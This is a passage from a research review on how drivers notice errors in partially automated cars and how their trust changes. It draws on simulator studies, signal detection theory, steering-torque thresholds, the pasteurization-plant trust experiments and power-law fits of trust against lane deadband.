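Most people left the car in control. Of those with usable recordings, 26 of 32 (81 percent) did not take over after the turn signals failed, and 24 of 33 (73 percent) did not take over after the ransomware message. The difference between the two failures was not significant.

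Only one of the six people who took over after the turn-signal failure reported noticing it. Payre and colleagues think most takeovers were a response to both the driving situation and the screen. But nobody took over on a third ride, which had the same kind of overtaking maneuver and no failure. Some drivers may have felt that something was missing without being able to name it, or the difference between six takeovers and none may have been partly luck. Either way, counting all six as people who saw an error and corrected it would be wrong.

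The ransomware message on the screen was hard to miss, but it affected people's attention more clearly than it affected takeovers. Twenty-four people went back to the puzzle after the message, compared with 32 after the turn-signal failure (p = 0.017). Some of those who didn't may have been watching the road or dealing with the message.

The trust ratings are harder to interpret. A companion paper, *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays*, reports that trust fell after the failures, especially after the ransomware message. In *Under pressure*, however, ratings of trust in the situation did not differ significantly between the three rides (p = 0.42), although people who took over gave lower ratings than those who didn't. The companion paper adds that participants seemed to distinguish the risks of a connected car from those of an automated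 one. That would be a sensible reason to leave the car in control, since someone who hacks the screen can't necessarily control the steering. People in Kaufman's experiment seem to have missed this distinction.

Taking over was not always the safer choice. One driver took control after the ransomware message and crashed about four seconds later.

### False alarms and misses

A car that warns of obstacles can report one that isn't there (a false alarm) or fail to report one that is (a miss). The two errors are the same size if measured by the number of obstacles the car gets wrong. But a false alarm may only make the driver glance at an empty road, while a miss can end in a crash.

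Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans' Trust*, had 80 people work on a visual search task while a simulated car drove and warned them of stopped vehicles. Each trial had 12 events. Depending on the group, the car made four false alarms, four misses, two of each, or no errors. Trust was significantly lower after four misses than after four false alarms (p < 0.001). Misses may have damaged trust more because they had worse consequences, since a driver who didn't take control in time set off the emergency brakes and lost points.

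Participants also saw more risk on curvy roads than on straight ones, and those who saw more risk trusted the car less. According to the paper's abstract, risky roads also strengthen the effects of the errors. None of the tests reported in the paper compares the effect of an error on curvy roads with its effect on straight ones, so that claim still needs evidence.

The kind of error also affects what people do next. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues summarize earlier research in which operators responded late to alerts, or ignored them, after false alarms (a loss of compliance). After misses, operators watched the system more closely and took over without being asked (a loss of reliance). Two drivers could therefore lose the same amount of trust but behave differently, one by ignoring the next alarm and the other by putting away a phone. An experiment that measured only takeovers would detect a response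 to misses but might miss the response to false alarms.

False alarms may matter more than overall reliability. In the second experiment of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, which included false alarms as well as misses, participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low. This result may not hold generally, because some earlier studies found that people made more use of more reliable warnings.

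Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, also report lower trust for misses than for false alarms, but their evidence is much weaker. Thirty people each took 16 simulated drives through fog toward an intersection. A screen then showed whether the car had detected an obstacle, along with advice to brake or go straight. The participant had seven seconds to choose. The advice was correct on 100, 75 or 50 percent of the drives, depending on the group.

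Their paper is inconsistent about the two kinds of drive, placing the pedestrian in the false-alarm drives in one passage and in the miss drives in another. The second version matches the usual meaning of the terms and the paper's later discussion, in which an uncorrected miss leads to a collision with a pedestrian. On that reading, trust averaged 3.57 out of 5 on drives where a false alarm was possible and 3.46 on drives where a miss was possible.

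Most of these drives had no error, because the advice was usually correct. Trust was about 0.09 points higher on the "false-alarm" drives than on the "miss" drives in the group that always received correct advice, and about 0.07 points higher in the group that received wrong advice half the time. Errors therefore can't explain most of the difference. People may feel less at ease when a pedestrian is about to cross. The statistics are also unreliable, since the test value printed for this difference is identical to the one for an unrelated comparison that was not significant (p = 0.092).

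The effect of reliability itself was much larger. Average trust was 4.05 with perfect advice, 3.40 when a quarter of it was wrong, and 3.09 when half was. Trust fell about twice as much with the first quarter of wrong advice as with the second. But a message before each drive also described the system's chance of success as "absolutely high", "relatively high" or "low", so the message may account for some of the difference.

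Lower trust did not lead these participants to reject good advice. They followed the advice on 100, 76 and 52 percent of drives, almost exactly as often as it was correct, and made the right choice 98 percent of the time overall. Li and colleagues consider following advice one of the best behavioral signs of trust, but in this experiment it mainly reflects how often the advice was right.

Participants made the right choice on nearly every drive with a pedestrian, but on only about 95 percent of drives without one. One participant said that errors were easier to find in the miss drives. A driver who sees one person at the roadside knows that the car has missed someone, but has to search the whole foggy intersection to be sure that an alarm is false. For a similar reason, "zero" was probably easier to catch than "two" in 2017.

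## Which driving errors people notice

People can catch a false announcement only by comparing it with what they see. They can also feel a driving error through the seat and, if their hands are on it, the steering wheel. But every car wanders a little, so the driver has to decide whether a wobble is an error or just the way this car drives. An error can lower trust only once the driver has judged it to be one. Drivers who trust the car to make no errors need more evidence before they believe one has happened.

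### Telling an error from ordinary wandering

Signal detection theory treats noticing as a decision under uncertainty. Researchers developed it in the 1950s, partly for radar operators who had to tell aircraft from clutter on the screen. A driver similarly has an impression of how far the car is off course, which varies even when nothing is wrong because roads are uneven, eyesight is imprecise and no car follows a perfect line. In tests of Level 2 cars summarized by the US Department of Transportation (2020), every system stayed in its lane on fresh pavement with clear markings, but somewhat off center.

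Whether a driver reports an error depends on sensitivity and on a criterion. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the amount by which an error shifts the driver's average impression, divided by the spread of the impressions. A larger deviation stands out more from the noise, so its *d′* is higher. The criterion is how strong an impression must be before the driver calls something an error. It depends on how often the driver expects errors and on how bad it would be to miss one, compared with reacting when there is none.

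Suppose that in normal driving a driver's impressions of drift toward the right-hand line average zero, with a standard deviation *s* of 10 centimeters. A real drift *e* of 15 centimeters raises the average to 15, so *d′* is 1.5. If the impressions follow a bell curve, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

*c = e/2 + (s²/e) · ln(odds against an error × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)*

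Two drivers agree that missing an error is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The trusting driver thinks one wobble in a hundred is a real error, so he reports one only when the car seems at least 23 centimeters or so off. The wary driver thinks one in ten is real, so her criterion is about 7 centimeters. If the car drifts and seems to both of them to be 18 centimeters off, she reports an error and he doesn't.

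| Actual drift | Trusting driver reports an error | Wary driver reports an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 25% |
| 15 cm | 22% | 79% |
| 25 cm | 59% | 97% |
| 40 cm | 96% | over 99% |

The chance that a driver reports a drift rises smoothly with its size, so there is no size at which drivers start to notice. Trust greatly affects how often drivers report a 15-centimeter drift but hardly affects reports of a 40-centimeter one. An experimenter who tested only the trusting driver on these two drifts would conclude that people miss smaller errors and notice larger ones, as the 2017 hypothesis predicts. But the wary driver, whose eyesight is just as good, reports most drifts of both sizes.

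The trusting driver isn't necessarily the worse supervisor. If he is right that only one wobble in a hundred is an error, the wary driver will raise about 25 false alarms for each real error and still miss a fifth of the errors. Alarm systems often go off falsely too, according to *Humans and Automation*, because their designers did not consider how rare the condition they were meant to detect was.

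Some wary drivers take over before the system makes an error. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study of a system that failed in a curve, one of the 32 drivers kept overriding the system and steered through the curve manually. That driver had reported low confidence in such systems.

Separating sensitivity from the criterion requires knowing how often people report errors when there are none. Andersen and colleagues counted the people who noticed a false number, but they don't report how many people who heard the correct number thought it was wrong. The people who heard "zero" may have been better at detecting the error than those who heard "two", or the alarming number may have made them more willing to say something was wrong.

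### Errors that drivers leave alone when they steer

Drivers also let small errors pass when no automation is involved. In *Preview control*, Godthelp points out that most steering models assume that the driver pays continuous attention and acts as an error-correcting mechanism. His own research at the Dutch institute TNO gave drivers a different strategy, in which they ignore an error as long as they have enough time to correct it.

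Godthelp, Milgram and Blaauw (1984) developed a measure called time to lane crossing to describe this strategy. They tested it on a straight road with an occlusion task, in which drivers chose how long to go without seeing the road. The times drivers chose corresponded closely to how long the car would have taken to reach the edge of its lane.

In *The limits of path error-neglecting in straight lane driving* (1988), Godthelp then studied when drivers start to correct the car's path. He told them to ignore path error until the last moment when they could still comfortably keep the car from crossing the line. The distance from the line at which they began to steer increased roughly linearly with the car's sideways speed. They therefore began to steer with roughly the same amount of time left before the car would cross the line, over a broad range of driving speeds.

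Suppose a driver always starts to correct her steering two seconds before her car would cross the lane line. If the car is drifting at 0.2 meters per second, she starts 0.4 meters from the line, and at 0.6 meters per second, she starts 1.2 meters away. She applies the same rule both times, but a researcher who recorded only her distance from the line would conclude that she is careless about the slow drift and strict about the fast one.

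Godthelp told his drivers to ignore errors, so the 1988 experiment shows how well people can judge the time left, not how often they use it up on an ordinary drive. The occlusion task is better evidence of what people choose to do, though it is still artificial. The woman's two seconds also come from simply dividing distance by sideways speed. *A comparison of different ways to approximate time-to-line crossing* reports that this shortcut estimates the smallest margins in normal driving poorly, and that a calculation allowing for the curve of the car's path did much better.

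People's tolerance of a drift in an automated car is weak evidence of trust if they tolerate the same drift in their own steering. A supervisor who doesn't intervene while the car runs 20 centimeters off center may have noticed the drift, estimated that nothing would happen for several seconds, and kept watching. To find out whether the automation makes a difference, a researcher would have to record how close the same person lets the car come to the line when steering it on the same road. If he corrects his own steering two seconds before the car would cross the line, but corrects the automated car only one second before, the extra second is a reasonable measure of his reliance on the automation.

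People could be relying on the car somewhat too much even if they leave the same margin as in manual driving. A person whose hands are in his lap needs time to reach the wheel, so he would have to react earlier to be equally safe.

### Errors that drivers feel in the steering wheel

The clearest measurements of how an error's size affects whether people notice it come from engineers who add a small turning force, or torque, to the steering wheel and ask people if they felt it. *Einfluss der haptischen Rückmeldung am Lenkrad auf das Fahrerverhalten* (Schneider, 2017) reviews this research, most of which aimed to design warnings that drivers can feel. Torque is measured in newton-meters (Nm). A 500-gram weight hung from the rim of an ordinary steering wheel produces about one Nm.

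In a 1994 study by Schumann, people used a steering wheel to place a pointer on a target on a screen, while the torque on the wheel changed for half a second at a time. Depending on how much torque was already on the wheel, a change had to reach 0.44 to 0.58 Nm for them to feel it half the time, and 0.57 to 0.74 Nm for them to feel it three-quarters of the time. If the smallest change they could feel varied along a bell curve, they would have felt at most about a tenth of changes of 0.2 Nm and at least 95 percent of changes of 1 Nm. So the probability of noticing a change rises steeply over a narrow range of torque, rather than jumping at a single threshold.

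Schumann found that the smallest change people noticed in the wheel's pull was only slightly larger when the wheel was already pulling harder. Schumann had expected a bigger difference, just as a coin is harder to feel when added to a heavy bag than to a light one. In a later simulator experiment by Neukum and colleagues, people noticed a change more readily when there was already some torque on the wheel.

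Neukum and colleagues also compared holding the wheel still with driving along a straight country road. Most people noticed a change of 0.75 Nm while holding the wheel still, but needed more than 1 Nm while driving. A plausible explanation, based on signal detection theory, is that a driver's own small steering movements add noise. The researchers recommend 1.5 to 2 Nm for a signal that drivers are sure to notice, and possibly more if it is very short or builds up slowly.

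Whether people notice an error depends on how suddenly it starts as well as how large it is. In a 2003 study by Buschardt, people noticed smaller changes when the torque rose within a tenth of a second than when it took a full second. In Neukum's simulator, people were more likely to notice a torque if it jumped to its full value than if it rose and fell gradually, and also if it lasted longer. A gradual error can therefore grow larger than a sudden one before anyone notices it.

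Duration may matter because drivers add up evidence of an error over time. In *Threshold versus Accumulator Frameworks of Manual Steering and Automation Takeover Initiation*, Goodridge, Billington and colleagues (2021) contrast this accumulator account with one in which drivers respond once the error reaches a fixed size. Suppose a driver has to accumulate 30 centimeter-seconds of visible error. She will respond to a steady offset of 30 centimeters after one second and to one of 10 centimeters after three. Under a fixed threshold of 20 centimeters, she would never respond to the smaller offset. Even if she accumulates evidence, she may still miss the smaller offset if she keeps glancing at her phone and has to start again each time.

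Most of this applies only when the driver's hands are on the wheel. A hands-free driver has to see the drift or feel it in the body. Feeling the motion does help drivers react. In simulator experiments cited by Schneider, drivers responded to a gust of wind about an eighth of a second sooner when the simulator moved with the picture. Simulators that don't move may therefore make drifts harder to notice than they are in a car.

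Safety engineers ask whether drivers can cope with a fault, which is different from whether drivers notice it. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, engineers assign each hazard to a controllability class. Class C0 is for hazards that drivers can control in general. In C1, at least 99 percent of drivers can usually avoid harm, in C2 at least 90 percent, and in C3 fewer than 90 percent. Reinelt and Lundquist (2006), in *Controllability of Active Steering System Hazards*, compare the definitions in several earlier standards and try to connect them with driving tests.

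In *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving*, Garbacik, Mastory and colleagues (2021) tested how well 61 people recovered from steering errors on a closed track, at up to 110 km/h. They modified a Jeep to steer itself hands-free and then turn the wheel wrongly without warning. Drivers with one hand on the wheel could recover from false torques as high as 1.7 Nm that rose at 5 Nm per second, reaching full strength in about a third of a second. Hand position, the size of the torque and how fast it rose all significantly affected how well drivers recovered.

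That limit of 1.7 Nm falls inside the range that Neukum and colleagues recommend for a signal nobody should miss. The comparison is rough because the cars and the tasks differed, but it suggests that a driver with a hand on the wheel will normally feel a sudden steering fault before it becomes too strong to correct. A fault too weak to feel can still carry the car slowly out of its lane if it persists, and then the driver has to see the drift.

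### Watching a car that rarely fails

A driver who has stopped watching the road cannot see a drift of any size. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how automation affects monitoring by having 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine sometimes missed a malfunction, and the participant then had to detect it.

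An automated routine detected malfunctions during four half-hour sessions. For some people, the share it detected stayed either high or low throughout. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people detected substantially fewer of the routine's failures if its reliability was constant. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman also found that people were worse at detecting failures when automation was constantly reliable.

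The constant conditions included both low and high reliability, so a car's predictability may be part of the danger for drivers, even if the car doesn't drive very well. If a car regularly hugs the right-hand line, the driver could get so used to it that they stop checking how close it gets.

When people only had to monitor the automation, however, they caught its failures very efficiently, no matter how reliable it was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A driver who only watches the road should then supervise the car well.

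Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), had people watch for road hazards during a 40-minute simulated automated drive. The participants had no other task, but their detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed. According to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), they detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning. The participants also described the monitoring as demanding and stressful.

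Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a follow-up in which researchers told 60 licensed drivers to look for vehicles that had stopped at intersections and were intruding into the drivers' lane, a hazard that the automation could not detect. Participants had to tell these vehicles apart from others that had stopped safely. Even in the first ten minutes, they detected at best about 88 percent of the dangerous ones, and their accuracy fell by between 7 and 21 percent over the 40 minutes.

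The difficulty of the judgment could explain why these drivers did worse than the people who monitored the flight simulation and had no other task. A car that sticks out slightly into the lane looks much like one that doesn't, so *d′* is low, and a small loss of attention causes drivers to miss many of these cars. If so, giving drivers nothing else to do helps them notice obvious failures but not subtle ones. However, the experiments differed in many other ways, and nobody has shown that the difficulty of the judgment is the cause.

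These hazards are also hard to place on a scale of error size. The car's path and speed stay normal until it reaches the intruding vehicle, so the driver can detect the problem only by watching the road ahead. A driver who judged the car by how smoothly it was driving would have no reason for concern until it was almost too late.

It is hard to say how much worse people would do on an ordinary trip. The participants knew exactly what to look for, which real drivers seldom do, but they also had no reason to fear a crash. Cabrall (2016) compared published experiments and found little overlap between the tasks in classic vigilance research and those in studies of drivers. The instructions and conditions also differed greatly between simulators and real roads, so the size of the decline in a simulator does not reliably predict the decline on a highway.

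Some evidence suggests that automation adds to the problem in real cars. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan with the Level 2 system on and off, and measured how quickly they responded to signals in a detection task. Performance worsened over time in both modes, but more with the automation on. In *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) also report a greater decline under automation. However, a detection task is only an indirect measure of whether drivers notice the car making a mistake, and Biondi's drivers did not have to catch any failures.

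Better automation could make drivers worse at monitoring it. In tests summarized by the US Department of Transportation, Level 2 cars had a problem about once every eight miles, mostly with staying in their lane. At 65 miles per hour, that is once every seven or eight minutes, which is often enough to remind a driver to watch. A driver whose car goes wrong once a month gets far fewer reminders and, according to signal detection theory, will also need stronger evidence to believe that the next wobble is an error.

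### Drifts that drivers see and tolerate

Attentive drivers seldom miss a drift that is taking them out of their lane. In a simulator study by Mole and colleagues, people left the road in only 0.25 percent of trials in which the automation failed without warning. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues reported a similar result from a highway in Phoenix, Arizona. Witt, Raisch and their colleagues all worked for BMW, which was developing hands-free driving systems.

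Twenty people drove hands-free in a car that looked like a new Level 2 model. A safety driver in the passenger seat secretly made the car drift toward the shoulder twice with each driver, once with an urgent alert and once without. He did this only when the driver was attentive and the shoulder was clear. All 18 drivers whose videos the researchers could analyze steered back after both drifts, and the safety driver never had to act first.

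Eight of these 18 said afterward that the system, not the driver, was responsible for the driving, but they still corrected the silent drift. People who wrongly believe the system is in charge evidently still notice when the car is leaving its lane, as long as they are looking at the road.

Several drivers nevertheless let one wheel cross the line before the car was back in its lane. Witt and colleagues suggest that they may have judged the risk for themselves, since there was plenty of room between the lane and the barrier. If so, they were ignoring a harmless error, as Godthelp described, and did so even past the line because the shoulder was empty. But some of them may have needed a moment to get their hands on the wheel, and the car kept drifting in the meantime. The researchers could have tested this by repeating the drift beside a barrier close to the lane, where only drivers who had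 been tolerating the error would have steered back sooner.

A few drivers overreacted, steering back so hard that the safety driver had to steady the car, even though they had the same empty shoulder beside them. Evidently, people who notice a drift of the same size can disagree about how serious it is.

The small errors that people miss are therefore mostly ones that build up slowly, can't be felt through the steering wheel, or happen while the driver is busy or has been watching for a long time. People also miss the error when the car fails to detect a hazard, however serious the consequences, because the car still appears to be driving normally. But an attentive driver will often have noticed a visible offset or a slow drift toward open space and decided that correcting it can wait.

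## How trust ratings fall as errors grow

Two drivers can notice the same drift in a self-driving car and lose very different amounts of trust. Few experiments with cars have measured how that loss grows with the size of the error, and much of what researchers believe about this comes from experiments with a simulated dairy.

### A milk plant with a faulty pump

In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) had people run a computer simulation of a milk pasteurization plant. A pump moved raw milk from a main vat to a heater. Milk that left the heater at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius counted as output, cooler milk went back to the vat, and hotter milk went to waste. The operators controlled the heating themselves but could either set the pump's flow rate by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, which put them in much the same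 position as a Level 2 driver.

The researchers could make the pump go wrong in two ways. It could deliver a different flow from the one requested, as when a car drifts from its intended path, or its display could show a false flow rate, as when the car in the 2017 study announced a false number. Either error could be constant or vary at random.

Any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. For example, an operator could correct for a pump that always delivers 10 percent too much by requesting 18.2 liters per second to get 20. A false display reading wouldn't affect the milk unless the operator acted on it. Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, which may be why a fault that wasted no milk could still reduce trust.

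This finding contradicts the first half of the 2017 hypothesis, since operators who overlooked a harmless error would have had no reason to trust the pump less. But the operators, like the people who rated the car's explanations online, could easily notice such errors, in their case because a faulty pump kept making them. The dairy study is therefore weak evidence of how many drivers would notice a small error.

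Operators who came to distrust one of the pump's functions also trusted its other function less, but they didn't lose trust in an independent component or in other systems. By analogy, a driver who sees the car wander in its lane might doubt that it can steer through a sharp bend, but still trust its emergency brakes. The boundary between functions may be less obvious in a car, though, because steering and braking can depend on the same cameras.

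Other researchers cite this experiment, and a related one that Lee and Moray published in 1992, as evidence for a second claim, that operators become less sensitive as errors get larger. If both claims are right, trust falls steeply at first and then levels off, a pattern called diminishing sensitivity. Comparing a perfect pump with a faulty one can support only the first claim. Testing the second requires varying the size of one kind of error while keeping everything else about it the same.

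### Small unpredictable errors and large constant ones

Lee and See conclude from the dairy experiment and a later one that a fault's effect on trust depends as much on its predictability as on its size. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant one. They say trust can grow despite a systematic fault if the operator can develop a way to deal with it. They also cite work in which people kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand.

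A driver can't ask a Level 2 car to aim a little further left, but can still learn what to expect from it. One car might always run 30 centimeters to the right of the center of its lane, while another strays up to 10 centimeters to either side without any pattern. The first car's error is at least three times as large, but after a few miles its driver knows where it will be in the next bend and can tell at once if it moves further over. The second car's driver has to judge each movement afresh. If the dairy is a good guide, the second driver will trust the car less.

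This is a problem for any curve that relates trust to error size alone. A researcher who compared these two cars might conclude that trust rises with error size, even though the ratings reflected predictability.

Predictability also affects whether a loss of trust is justified. A constant offset is a bias that may never cause harm. Random wandering could mean that the system can't reliably detect the lane, in which case the next movement might be much larger than any so far. A driver may therefore be right to trust the wandering car less, even though its errors have been smaller.

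### A replication with nine people

For a doctoral thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the dairy and repeated the experiment. The original operators, in the 1980s, were fewer than a dozen engineering students. The new ones were twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. After at least eight training sessions, each of them ran nine versions of the plant, covering every combination of pump error and display error, and rated their trust after every run by marking a 100-millimeter line. The analysis includes only nine of the students, because the other three let the milk in the main vat run too low, which crashed the plant.

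With the constant error, the pump delivered 10 percent more than the requested flow. The random error averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 2 percent, so the pump was typically off by about 1.6 percent. If the simulation drew a new error at each of the 80 steps in a run, the largest would usually be around 5 percent. Lee and See write that an automated system's worst behavior has an especially strong influence on trust, but here even the worst random error would be about half the size of the constant one. If the random error still reduced trust more, as Lee and See report in their summary of the earlier work, its unpredictability would have to be the reason.

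The table gives the average trust in the pump for each version of the plant. The averages in the last row and column are calculated from the nine results.

| What the pump delivered | Correct display | Display 10% too high | Display off at random | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requested flow | 83.8 | 82.5 | 74.7 | 80.3 |
| 10% too much | 80.2 | 75.9 | 72.8 | 76.3 |
| Random error | 84.9 | 78.6 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
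| Average | 83.0 | 79.0 | 74.9 | |

Muir and Moray found that errors in the flow and on the display both affected trust. In the replication, only the display had a significant overall effect (p = 0.04). Trust was about eight points lower with a randomly wrong display than with a correct one. This result would no longer be significant after a correction for comparing three displays, which would raise the p-value to about 0.13.

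Predictability also affected trust differently for the two kinds of error. Random errors on the display reduced trust about twice as much as constant ones, as Lee and See's summary would suggest. But random errors in the flow didn't reduce trust at all, while constant ones reduced it by four points. Jieun Lee's proposed explanation is that students cared a great deal about their score, the share of the milk they pasteurized successfully. The score averaged about 91 percent when the pump delivered too much, compared with about 95 percent when it was correct or randomly wrong. If trust followed the score, these students were judging the pump by its results, which would be the opposite of the original finding that a fault with no effect on performance still lowers trust.

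However, nine people are too few to settle whether small errors reduce trust. If individual responses to a wrong flow varied as much as responses to a wrong display, the true effect of the constant flow error could be anything from a gain of about four points to a loss of about twelve. The experiment would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss only if the loss was about eleven points or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate one.

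Some of the students may not have known what was wrong. Nine of the original twelve said they were aware of errors, but they couldn't say how the errors in the flow differed from those on the display. The pump in the replication also started at 20 liters per second, while a picture of the original plant shows 80. Jieun Lee suggests that larger values might have helped people understand the errors. A 2 percent deviation is 1.6 liters per second at the higher rate but 0.4 at the lower one, so the same percentage error may have been visible in the original experiment and nearly invisible in the replication.

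The students in Japan also left the pump in automatic mode for 64 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent in the original study. Jieun Lee thinks this may reflect how common automation has become since the 1980s. Low confidence may also have contributed, because the students said they found the task hard and expected to score better in automatic mode. People who expect a machine to do better than they can may keep trusting it after errors that would reduce a more confident operator's trust.

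FORRT's page on *Trust in automation. Part II*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of the experiment, by Lee and colleagues (2021), and marks it as failed. The replication mainly tested which belief best predicts trust as people get to know a machine, so that verdict doesn't mean that small errors leave trust unchanged. Muir and Moray had found that the best predictor at first was faith in how the machine would handle future situations, while the new data pointed to dependability, or how far people could count on the machine to do its job.

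In a later thesis, Jieun Lee repeated the task with male and female engineering students and concluded that the occurrence and type of failures may have relatively little effect on trust in this kind of task. The original finding on harmless errors is therefore less secure than its frequent citation suggests. It would be a weak basis for claims about cars if there were no evidence from driving.

### Cars that wander within their lane

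Price, Venkatraman and colleagues (2016), in *Psychophysics of Trust in Vehicle Control Algorithms*, came closest to measuring how trust varies with the size of a car's errors. Psychophysics is the study of how physical quantities, such as a lamp's brightness, relate to what people experience. They treated the car's steering as the physical quantity and trust as the experience.

The researchers had people ride in a driving simulator with several steering algorithms that differed in their deadband, which is how far the car can drift sideways before the system corrects it. A car with a small deadband stays close to the center of its lane, while one with a large deadband may drift most of the way to the line before the system steers it back. Following the method of constant stimuli, the researchers chose a fixed set of deadbands in advance and presented each one to the participants. After experiencing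 an algorithm, participants rated their trust on a questionnaire.

People trusted the cars less as the deadband grew, even though all of them were supposed to stay between the lines and a driver would have had little reason to take over from any. This agrees with the original dairy experiment and with the online study in which a wrong explanation lowered trust in a car that was driving perfectly.

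Trust fell according to a power law. In its usual form, with *T* for trust and *D* for the deadband, such a law is

*T = a · D^(−b)*

where *a* sets the overall level of trust and the exponent *b* sets how strongly trust responds to the deadband. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, *log T = log a − b · log D*, with an intercept of *log a* and a slope of *−b*. Every doubling of the deadband multiplies trust by the same factor, 2^(−b).

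The study's abstract gives the power law without its exponent, so the three drivers in the next table are invented. All three rate their trust at 8 out of 10 when the car wanders up to 10 centimeters to either side.

| Deadband on each side | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.3 | *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 20 cm | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| 40 cm | 7.0 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 80 cm | 6.5 | 4.3 | 2.8 |

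The driver with an exponent of 0.3 loses 1.5 points over the 10 centimeters between the first two systems but only 1 point over the 40 centimeters between the last two, so the early loss is six times as large per centimeter. A law of this form is steepest at small deadbands for any exponent *b* above zero, and the size of the exponent only determines how much trust is lost overall. If the power law instead described the loss of trust, like the curves compared at the start, small errors would matter more per centimeter only if the exponent were below 1.

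A power law of the first kind can't hold down to a perfectly steady car, because it would predict infinite trust when the deadband is zero. The curve must flatten somewhere below the smallest deadband tested, where people may well not notice the car wandering. The result is therefore compatible with a threshold for noticing, but that threshold would have to be lower than the hypothesis suggests, since trust was already falling among cars that stayed in their lane.

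A power law can also be hard to distinguish from a straight line. For the driver with an exponent of 0.3, a straight line drawn between the ratings at 20 and 40 centimeters would be off by only about 0.14 points at 30 centimeters, far too little for a questionnaire to detect in one person. If the line ran from 10 to 80 centimeters instead, its largest gap from the curve would be more than a full point. The case for diminishing sensitivity therefore depends on the range of deadbands the experiment covered as well as on how well the curve fit.

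The shape of the curve suggests that drivers in the simulator may have responded much more to how precisely the car steered than to how close it came to leaving the lane. In a lane with 90 centimeters of free space on each side, a car drifting at 0.2 meters per second would cross the line four seconds after reaching the edge of a 10-centimeter deadband. At the edges of the 20-, 40- and 80-centimeter deadbands, it would have 3.5, 2.5 and 0.5 seconds left. If trust fell in proportion to the time lost, the step from 40 to 80 centimeters should reduce it four times as much as the step from 10 to 20. The power law predicts a smaller drop from the larger step.

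Price and colleagues propose that a steering algorithm, like a display or warning, can signal what a car is capable of. A system that holds the center of the lane seems highly capable, while one that merely stays between the lines seems less so. But a car can steer very precisely and still fail to recognize a stopped truck, so its steering may be a poor guide to its other abilities. If drivers infer general competence from precise steering, engineers who reduce the deadband could raise trust in abilities that haven't improved, and drivers might then look away more often.

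### A second analysis, and differences between people

Domeyer, Venkatraman and colleagues (2018) extended the work in *Characterizing Driver Trust in Vehicle Control Algorithm Parameters* with data on new steering algorithms. They used Bayesian statistics, which combine an earlier estimate with new data. For example, if the first experiment gives an estimated exponent near 0.3 and the second gives 0.5, the combined estimate falls between them, closer to the one from the more precise experiment.

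The researchers also tested whether other characteristics of the algorithms helped predict trust, but including them didn't improve the model. That makes sideways movement a reasonable measure of error size for this purpose. Other characteristics, such as jerky corrections, could still affect trust, because an experiment can easily miss a weak influence. Three of the four researchers had worked on the first study, so a test by an independent group would add more confidence.

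People in the 2016 experiment differed substantially in how much they trusted the car overall and in how much the deadband affected that trust. The difference in sensitivity matters more for supervision. In the invented table, all three drivers trust a steady car equally, but at 80 centimeters one still rates their trust at 6.5 while another rates it at 2.8. A warning or steering style that suits one could be useless or annoying to the other.

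Fitting a separate curve to each person also reduces the risk that a smooth average hides individual thresholds. Some risk remains because the model assumes that everyone's ratings follow a power law and differ only in intercept and slope. If a driver rated every system 8 until the deadband reached 40 centimeters, and 3 from then on, the results would show a steep slope, and the step could be seen only in the individual ratings.

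Drivers' confidence in their own ability may explain some of the differences. Lee and See describe a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers were confident of the way, than in an unfamiliar one. Drivers who are confident in their own steering might likewise lose more trust in a car that doesn't hold a steady line.

Expectations probably contribute as well. According to Lee and See, people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it once they find that it isn't. They learn the most from the first small error, because it shows that the machine can be wrong. They learn less from a second error, even one twice as large. Diminishing sensitivity could therefore be a sensible response to evidence rather than a failure to appreciate how serious large errors are.

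### How people judge forecasts that miss

Research on forecasts also supports diminishing sensitivity. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity*, begin by asking whether people will use self-driving cars and other algorithms that outperform humans, but their nine studies, with 4,820 participants in all, concern forecasting errors. Each additional unit of error mattered less to people than the one before. People also chose between methods according to how likely each seemed to give a nearly perfect answer and, other things being equal, preferred the method whose performance varied more.

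An example shows how these preferences are connected. If a human forecaster is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half, and an algorithm is always off by 4, the algorithm has the smaller average error (4 instead of 5). But if people's dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error, the human causes an average dissatisfaction of about 1.6 and the algorithm causes 2. People will then choose the human, who has a chance of being right. Dietvorst and Bharti also found that people were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict, because no algorithm can often be nearly perfect in those cases.

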